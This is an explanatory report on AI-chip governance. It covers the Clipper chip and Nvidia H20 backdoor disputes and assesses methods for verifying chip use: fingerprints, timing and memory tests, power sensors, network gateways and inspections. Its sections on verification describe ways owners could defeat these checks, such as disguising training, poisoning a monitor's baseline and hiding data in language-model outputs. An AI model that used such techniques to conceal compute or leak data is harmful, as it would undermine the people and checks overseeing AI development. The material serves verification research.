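*Technical Options* proposes a quicker route that would not need a new GPU. An independent team could build the guarantee processor into a network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster, in two to four years if integration went smoothly. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary in its cloud. But a guarantee processor there could not monitor traffic that stays on the faster links between GPUs. In Nvidia's NVL72 system, those links connect 72 GPUs, so the card could reveal a training run across thousands of chips but not the details of work inside one group of 72. An owner could also replace the card with an ordinary one unless the GPU checked for it before running, and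 only Nvidia could add that check.

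## Backdoor disputes: the Clipper chip and Nvidia's H20

Licences and off-switches guard against misuse by the chip's owner. Buyers may worry instead that the manufacturer or its government can secretly control the chip. A hidden way around a device's normal security is called a backdoor, and a buyer in another country may see a governance mechanism as one. This distrust arose over the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip, in the 1990s and complicated Nvidia's return to the Chinese market in 2025.

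### The Clipper chip, 1993–1996

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. The US government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency hurriedly designed an alternative. Matt Blaze, who was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government persuaded AT&T to switch, partly by agreeing to buy a significant number of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each.

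The alternative was the Clipper chip, which the government announced in April 1993. It relied on key escrow, in which someone other than the users keeps a copy of the key to their messages. US law treated encryption products as munitions and required a licence to export them, but the government encouraged companies to adopt Clipper by letting them freely export products that contained it. CNAS later proposed a similar incentive for AI chips.

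Each Clipper chip had its own secret unit key U. Two government agencies each held one share of it, and neither share revealed anything without the other. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF):

LEAF = E_F(serial number, E_U(K), checksum).

Here K is the 80-bit key for that call, E_U is encryption with the unit key, and E_F is encryption with a "family key" that all the chips shared. Police with a wiretap would read the serial number with the family key, get the two shares of U from the agencies, and then recover K.

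A user could have blocked government access by not sending the LEAF, so the receiving chip refused to decrypt a call until it had a valid one. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not verify that E_U(K) contained the right key. It could check only the 16-bit checksum.

In 1994 Blaze showed that the Clipper chip's 16-bit checksum was too short. A made-up Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF) passes a 16-bit check about once in 65,536 attempts. At an illustrative rate of ten attempts a second, a user would find one in about two hours on average. The other party's device would accept the call, and the encryption would be as strong as before, but the government could not recover the key. With a 64-bit checksum, the same search would take about 58 billion years. Blaze used only the chip's normal interface, so he did not need to open its tamper-resistant package.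 As with AMD's microcode check, the flaw was in the designers' choice of check.

An AT&T spokesman replied, in an article archived by the EFF, a digital-rights group, that Blaze had tested a different product. Blaze had used Tessera, a computer card with a related chip, and the spokesman maintained that users of the Clipper telephone could not access the LEAF. NIST (1994) considered the design objective met because the voluntary scheme gave users secure communications while allowing lawful wiretaps. This defence has some merit, since a criminal willing to build a modified device could have used different encryption, but that also weakens the case for escrow. Frankel and Yung later attacked the Clipper chip itself in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*. In one attack, a receiving device accepted a LEAF from one chip alongside messages from another.

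The Clipper chip was defunct by 1996, and AT&T was the only company that ever made a full product with it. Blaze believes escrow would have failed even with a sound checksum. A database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves. Software encryption was also becoming almost free, while Clipper required special hardware.

The second reason does not apply well to AI chips. A telephone user in 1996 could use a free program instead of Clipper, but a buyer who distrusts Nvidia needs another company's chips, which may be slower or scarce.

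Clipper is also weaker evidence than its reputation suggests for the common warning that outsiders will exploit a government backdoor. The flaw Blaze found let users escape the government's control, but it did not let strangers listen to their calls. The risk to users came from the key database, and Blaze does not report that anyone stole it.

### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful relative of the H100, to comply with US limits on sales to China. The US government blocked those sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip and submit supporting documents (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*).

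Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the CAC's announcement. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted location tracking on exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts who said Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. The regulator gave no technical evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

The first point was true. Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, and a White House plan published the previous week had proposed exploring location checks. The second may refer to people such as Representative Foster, who had told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking was already built into Nvidia's chips. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Foster also proposed a rule to prevent unlicensed chips from starting, but he did not say that Nvidia had already installed such a function.

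A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and any fine that followed would be at most 500,000 yuan for a company. The greater threat was a formal security review. In 2023 the CAC took 51 days to review and fail the American memory maker Micron, and some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its chips.

Nvidia denied the allegation the same day and published a longer reply in August, also issued in Chinese, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025). Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* called built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and used Clipper as its historical example. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

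Nvidia's reply gave buyers no way to check whether the chips had a backdoor. People's Daily had demanded "convincing security proofs", and another state media outlet, Yuyuan Tantian, said a hardware backdoor could shut the chips down remotely, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. The columnist Wang Xinxi, quoted in Asia Times, pointed to encrypted areas in Nvidia's chips where a backdoor could be hidden. Those areas are a reason for doubt but not evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia cannot remove the doubt while the firmware stays closed.

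Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that by 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government work. Security was probably not the only motive. Geopolitechs describes growing scepticism in China after US officials publicly called the H20 outdated and argued that selling it would hold back the Chinese chip maker Huawei.

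### What followed in 2026

In February 2026, two months after President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any there (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). The lack of sales alone does not show how much of the delay came from Chinese reluctance and how much from US licensing.

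Some Chinese organisations still want Nvidia's chips despite fears of a backdoor. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) relayed a Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents covering projects worth about $3.2 billion. Many of the projects relied on restricted Nvidia chips such as the H100 and H200, and the buyers included ventures backed by local governments and state-owned engineering groups. Some of the projects were only plans, so the total overstates the number of chips already in use.

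Nvidia has had to promote Fleet Intelligence, its read-only monitoring software, without appearing to confirm China's suspicions. According to Wccftech, the company says that neither it nor a remote attacker can use any feature of its GPUs to disable them.

The software's published source code cannot confirm this, because it does not show what the GPU's firmware can do. The service's attestation does not help either, because it excludes Hopper-generation GPUs such as the H20.

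In 2025 Nvidia defended monitoring software on the grounds that it runs with the user's knowledge and consent. Under the requirement Nvidia announced in November 2026, overseas neoclouds will still know about the software, but they will have to accept it to do business with the company. Foster's planned licensing bill would go further, towards the control that Nvidia denied having.

### The case against built-in controls

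A remote shutdown function needs code with enough privilege to stop the chip and a key that authorises the command. If every chip has the same code and trusts the same key, one flaw in the code or theft of the key could affect them all. If an attacker stopped 2 million H100s whose time was worth $2 an hour each, the owners would lose $96 million a day. Nvidia says its GPUs are also used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, where a shutdown could endanger people.

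Nvidia objects most strongly to controls fixed in hardware, because owners cannot remove a flaw from them. This criticism applies to Petrie's embedded off-switch, which is permanent so that a cheating owner cannot remove it, but this also means the manufacturer cannot repair it. Firmware is easier to repair but also easier to attack.

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* argues that location features could hurt sales of American chips by making them look like instruments of US regulation and letting suppliers in Europe and Israel present themselves as neutral. CSIS cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter partly because of concerns about US control through its software. It also expects Beijing to present even limited tracking as a reason to buy Chinese chips.

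The H20 dispute supports this argument, but it also shows that Nvidia cannot avoid suspicion by leaving the feature out. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of a chip that, according to Nvidia, had no such feature. A proposal in Congress and closed firmware were enough to make the accusation plausible.

### The case for them

CNAS argues that Clipper was a bad design in a broad category that also includes good ones. It contrasts Clipper with Apple's Secure Enclave, which blocks unauthorised software and helps deter theft without giving a government access to the owner's data. It says a well-designed mechanism does not need secret monitoring or a backdoor. For example, a location check can confirm that a chip is outside China without revealing its exact position or what it is computing.

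The dangers also vary with what each mechanism allows.

| Feature | What an outsider can do without the owner's help | What a thief gains from the key |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper's key escrow | Read a tapped call, with both shares of the unit key | The contents of calls |
| Remote shutdown | Stop any chip that can receive the command | The power to stop those chips |
| Offline licence | Refuse the next licence | Free licences |
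| Location check | Nothing, because the owner has to connect the chip | False replies for that chip |
| Signed firmware update | Nothing, until someone installs it on the chip | Altered firmware that the chip will accept |

Nvidia's warning about hackers is most convincing for remote shutdown. A thief with an offline-licensing key could free chips from the licensing requirement but could not use the key to switch off anyone's chip. Destroying the regulator's key, however, would eventually stop every chip.

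Manufacturers already have much of the power that critics fear. Nvidia could sign firmware that limits or disables a chip, and owners who install its updates would be unlikely to notice beforehand. It openly used part of this power with the mining limiter. CNAS notes that some chip companies already sell operating licences that let them remotely deactivate certain features.

Nvidia's power to sign firmware updates is not quite a kill switch, because a buyer can refuse an update. An owner who keeps an inspected version in a disconnected data centre is safe from anything Nvidia signs later. A governance rule that makes the chip stop without regular updates would remove that protection. It would also give a government a formal role in a decision that currently belongs to the manufacturer and the owner.

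Supporters of location checks also argue that the checks would change little. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, argues that chips already transmit readings such as temperature and power use, so software could add location to those readings. But CSIS notes that the chips have no network connection of their own. The readings leave the building only if the owner's server sends them, so an owner who sends none today would notice the change.

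### How a wary buyer could check

Testing a chip from the outside cannot rule out a backdoor. Suppose a hidden shutdown command works only with a secret 128-bit value. A tester who tried a trillion values a second for a year would cover about one in 10^19 of the possibilities. Blaze could search for a valid LEAF because its checksum was only 16 bits long.

A buyer can still make a backdoor harder to use by keeping chips in a disconnected data centre, where remote commands cannot reach them, or by monitoring connected sites for unusual traffic, as China's Ministry of State Security advised shortly before the summons. Neither precaution would stop a hidden timer that disabled a chip on a set date.

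To look for such a timer, the buyer needs the firmware's source code. Publishing it would let laboratories in any country search for commands that halt the chip or send data out. But the published code might not be the code that Nvidia installed. Reproducible builds address this. If developers remove differences such as embedded dates, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, and can check that

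H(compiled source) = H(installed firmware),

where H is a hash function and both sides leave out Nvidia's signature, which the buyer cannot recreate.

A buyer who distrusts the chip should not rely on its attestation report for the firmware's hash, because a malicious boot ROM could report whatever hash the buyer expected. The buyer could instead read the card's stored firmware directly from the memory chip, and check the downloaded file for the GSP's firmware, which arrives with the driver. If any of the firmware were encrypted, Nvidia would also have to provide the means to decrypt it.

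Independent inspection has to cover what remains, mainly the boot ROM and the circuits. The buyer could choose chips at random from its own stock, so the manufacturer could not prepare special samples. Dismantling about 3,000 chips would give a 95 per cent chance of catching an alteration present in one chip in 1,000. That would use up 1 per cent of an order of 300,000 H20s, worth about $36 million at the prices Asia Times reported. A backdoor in the design itself would be in every chip, so inspectors could examine any of them, but they would need Nvidia's design files to know which circuits did not belong.

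Nvidia has commercial reasons to refuse this access. The US government has a security reason, because a Chinese laboratory searching the firmware for backdoors might also find ordinary flaws and keep them for use against export controls. Openness is therefore better suited to a mechanism whose security does not depend on hiding its code, such as flexHEG's guarantee processor, than to a GPU.

An inspection also covers only the version inspected. If several parties had to approve each update, as under flexHEG, the buyer's government could stop a release that added a shutdown command. A less demanding safeguard would be a public log of every signed release, with chips refusing any firmware whose hash was not listed. Nvidia or a US agency could still publish a harmful update, but it could not secretly send one to a single customer, and the customer's experts could examine each release before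 installing it.

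## Checks that do not depend on the chip's own firmware

A public log of firmware releases would not show which release a particular chip was running, and an attacker who controlled the firmware or the keys could falsify the chip's own report. Several methods avoid relying on that report by measuring the chip, its power supply or its network traffic from outside.

### The case for separate hardware

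*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives several reasons to doubt the security features inside AI chips. Researchers working alone on small budgets have defeated features built by leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's protected-computing and root-of-trust technology. Outsiders also have little financial reason to report flaws. Nvidia had no programme to pay for reports, and other companies rarely offered more than $100,000 even for a critical hardware flaw. A flaw that let thousands of chips evade a rule could be worth far more to a smuggler.

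Chip makers have commercial reasons to limit security, because it can slow a chip or delay its release. If a chip checks its own AI work, repairing a flaw in its silicon may mean replacing the whole chip. A separate checking device can come from suppliers the verifier trusts, and inspectors can attach it to chips already in use. But it has to infer what the chip is doing from outside, so its results have a margin of error.

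The paper therefore proposes six layers of verification: the chip's own security features, taps on network links, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should eventually be able to verify compliance alone, so a firmware flaw would defeat only one of them. When the paper appeared in July 2025, the taps and sensors were mostly ideas, but researchers have since tested some of the pieces.

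### Recognising a chip by its physical differences

Location checks rely on a stored key that an owner with a laboratory might copy. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying each GPU by the small differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model.

One check uses a program that makes the GPU's processing units race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter varies from chip to chip, and a record of that order over many rounds forms the fingerprint. A number called the seed sets which threads take part and how long each one waits, so every seed produces a different fingerprint. Before a chip's sale, the verifier would run the program with many secret seeds and store the results. Later it would send the chip one of the unused seeds and compare the result with the stored one.

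Tee and Happel tested fingerprinting on 24 Nvidia H200s rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran each GPU ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They treated eight of each ten runs as the stored record and the other two as later checks. A single check identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time, and taking the better match of two checks raised this to 100 per cent. With so few chips, even the perfect score is compatible with an error rate of 1.5 per cent, or 1,500 mistakes in a fleet of 100,000. Tee and Happel do not know whether fingerprints stay stable after shipping, restarts and changes in temperature.

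The run time is a more serious problem for location checks. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, but signal travel time is only 17 milliseconds longer for a chip in Shenzhen than for one in Kuala Lumpur. An owner could hide that difference by making the program run 0.6 per cent faster, perhaps by raising the chip's clock speed. The method would need a much shorter program, or a very accurate figure for how fast the chip can run it.

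Altered firmware cannot replay an old answer, because each check uses a new seed. If seeds were 32-bit numbers, computing every answer in advance would take about 395 years, and only the genuine chip could do it. The greater danger is that an owner could build a model that predicts the chip's answers. Tee and Happel think ruling this out would take several rounds of attempted attacks, and they suggest using many different fingerprinting programs. Firmware could also disturb the timing to spoil a fingerprint, but the chip would then fail the check. Passing the check identifies the chip but does not establish that its firmware is genuine.

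The verifier has to trust its own stored records instead of the chip's key. Recording enough seeds to use one a day for five years, with eight runs per seed, would take about 12 hours per chip. Anyone who stole the records could impersonate the chips from anywhere, as they could with stolen keys. Chips already in use have no records, so inspectors would first have to find and register them.

### Timing a chip's work and memory

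A verifier can also set a GPU a task and infer from the response time whether the chip is busy with something else. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested four such tasks on Nvidia's H100 and the older T4, assuming that the owner might have altered both the server and the GPU's firmware.

Three of the tasks occupy the GPU's processing units: searching for an input whose hash falls below a target, doing a long chain of calculations that can't be split among processors, and multiplying large matrices. Running a language model at the same time slowed the answers, and larger models slowed the search and the matrix task more than smaller ones did.

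An owner could avoid that delay by pausing the hidden work whenever a task arrived. The verifier would have to send tasks continuously to prevent this, and doing so raised power consumption, took up memory and slowed the legitimate work.

The fourth task tests memory, and the owner cannot defeat it by pausing. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's 80 gigabytes with random data that the owner cannot compress. At unpredictable moments, it sends nonces and asks for a hash that depends on them and the stored data. If the owner moved the data into the server's ordinary memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. In the experiment, this added more than 350 milliseconds, enough to detect over a network. A 72-billion-parameter model did not fit beside the test data, so the GPU's answers arrived late.

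The memory test uses little power but occupies three-quarters of the GPU's memory, so it is better suited to chips that should be idle, for example under a treaty that pauses training, than to chips doing permitted work. A hidden job that fits in the remaining 20 gigabytes could still use all of the processing units.

Firmware cannot fake a correct hash without access to the data, but another GPU of the same model could store the data and reply instead. Monfared and colleagues accept this weakness because their method recognises only the model of a GPU. The verifier needs to trust its own clock and to know how fast an unmodified GPU would answer. Monfared and colleagues described the tests as rough indicators, and did not set pass marks or measure how often the tests would miss hidden work or wrongly flag an honest owner.

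### Reading the power supply

Power sensors work without running anything on the owner's GPU. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200. The probe detects the magnetic field that the current produces, so firmware can change the reading only by changing how much current the GPU draws.

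A classifier sorted 930 five-second traces of GPU current into training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI computing. The traces covered 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The classifier was right 97 per cent of the time on models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current when the GPU updated the model's parameters. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent at 38,000 samples a second instead of 10 million, so a cheaper sensor might be enough.

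An owner could try to disguise this pattern. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 traces of training disguised in four ways, such as slowing the work or mixing it with inference. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three, and it caught at least 99 per cent of the training in three of the four cases. The exception was low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added parameters, mixed with inference. The classifier caught between 48 and 88 per cent of this training, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip in current raised the figure to at least 98 per cent.

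The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so an owner using them would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to finish in the same time.

Two months later, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a different approach on an H200. Its monitor learned only the owner's declared work (reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle) and flagged anything else, rather than learning what training looks like. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that many chips raised together.

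The baseline is the weak point, because someone has to record it on the owner's GPU. Kimpson set the alarm threshold from 340 five-second recordings, about 28 minutes of declared work. In one test, adding 18 recordings of training (90 seconds) to the baseline was enough to make the monitor miss every instance of training that ran alongside inference. False alarms did not increase and the monitor still detected ordinary training, so neither the false-alarm rate nor a simple test would have alerted the verifier to the problem.

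A verifier needs to supervise the recording of the baseline and make sure the owner cannot train during it. The baseline also has to cover several days, since one recorded in a single session flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.

A classifier that works on one set of recordings can also work poorly on another. Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to his own measurements from the same GPU model. The version trained with examples of disguised training caught all three of his runs that combined training and inference, but labelled all the prompt reading as training. The version without those examples mislabelled only 2.4 per cent of the prompt reading but missed one of the three runs entirely. Both studies used single GPUs, and Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

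A power meter is much less useful for measuring how much computing took place, because the energy that each operation uses varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate the most work that an owner could hide within an honest-looking energy total:

hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × D + ΔE] / r_hidden.

Here D is the number of declared operations, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy each could plausibly use, ΔE is the uncertainty about overheads such as cooling, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation can use. An owner can run the declared work efficiently and use the saved energy for hidden work. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

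On Nvidia's A100 GPUs, the worst-case limit on hidden work was 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. It can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work can use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster. One known schedule would hide at least 41 per cent. The limit fell to 5.9 per cent when the verifier could re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions. In a 10,000-chip data centre, that would still allow about 590 chips' worth of hidden work.

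One power meter for a whole building would be cheaper than a probe on every GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines whether such a meter could detect the regular pattern in power use from a large training run, but it tests this only on simulated data.

### Recording what enters and leaves

A data centre that secretly trained a model would have to send the model, or at least its answers, somewhere else to use them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing a gateway on every link between the data centre and the outside world. It would work as follows:

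1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet's header that could carry a hidden message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing cannot carry one.
2. It hashes the contents and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data.
3. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the owner has to send the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility re-runs the declared work to confirm that it produces that data.

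If the owner had misreported one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 random records would expose it with a probability of

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 96 per cent.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. Optical splitters, passive devices that copy a light signal, let each side watch what the other's equipment sends. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side contributes to them and commits to its contribution before seeing the other's.

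Altered GPU firmware could not change hashes computed outside the chip, but it could hide information in a language model's answers. Such models choose each token partly at random, and re-running them does not always reproduce the same choice. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that reproduced answers exactly would remove most of the room for hidden data.

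The gateway also needs guards or cameras to ensure that the building has no other connection. Cankaya's team has a design and a slow software simulation, and expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

Taps between individual chips would reveal more about the work, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that manufacturers would have to redesign the connections. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic instead, much like RAND's "fixed set". For example, a group of 128 chips could have an outside link fast enough to send text but too slow for the updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could enforce this limit with network equipment, without relying on the chips or seeing any code.

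The facility that re-runs the work is harder to arrange, and Scher and Thiergart call one that both sides trust "a tall order". The verifier would supply and secure the computers, and the owner would control what information left the building. To reproduce a result closely, the verifier may need the same kind of chip as the owner, and that chip could contain the backdoor or flaw the verifier is worried about. Emulating the chip in software would avoid this, but one expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* put the overhead at roughly 10,000 times.

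### Visiting the site

Inspections do not need new technology. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, compare a random sample of serial numbers with export records, and install cameras to see whether any chips leave. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. The agency uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors worldwide.

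A visit can still miss diverted chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 indictment of three men linked to Supermicro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme replaced servers that were already gone with non-working copies that carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The paper recommends checking that the equipment works, examining the labels for tampering, and confirming the identity of the company's representatives.

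GPU fingerprints could help more in on-site inspections than in remote location checks, because an inspector beside the server does not need to time the response. A dummy server could not run the fingerprinting program, and a working GPU with a false serial number would not match the fingerprint stored for that number.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that BIS or its auditors could ask buyers at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips. If a buyer had diverted a tenth of its chips, 30 requests would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one diverted chip. Remote video tours would cost less than visits, but an owner could stage them or use AI to generate the video.

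The main constraint on visits is staff. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald do not expect this to fully close its resource gap. They propose that accredited private auditors do some of the work.

| Method | Main cost | What the owner must allow | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU fingerprints | Recording each chip before sale | Remote tests on the GPU | Tested on 24 GPUs |
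| Timing and memory tests | Slower work and more power, or most of the GPU's memory | Remote tests on the GPU | Tested on two GPU models; error rates unknown |
| Power sensors | One per GPU, or fewer with larger errors | Sensors on site and a supervised baseline | Tested on single GPUs |
| Network taps | A few months of engineering for a demonstration device | Taps on every outside link and storage of the traffic | Design and simulation |
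| Re-running declared work | A separate secure data centre | Use of its models, data and code there | No facility that both sides trust |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors' time and travel | Entry to the building and inventory records | In use |

Sensors, taps and inspections work only at sites the verifier knows about. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because an owner can spread a training run across many small sites.

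Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could also reveal a hidden site or an attempt to tamper with the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom might notice and report a violation. But a state could use a smaller, more closely watched team, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.
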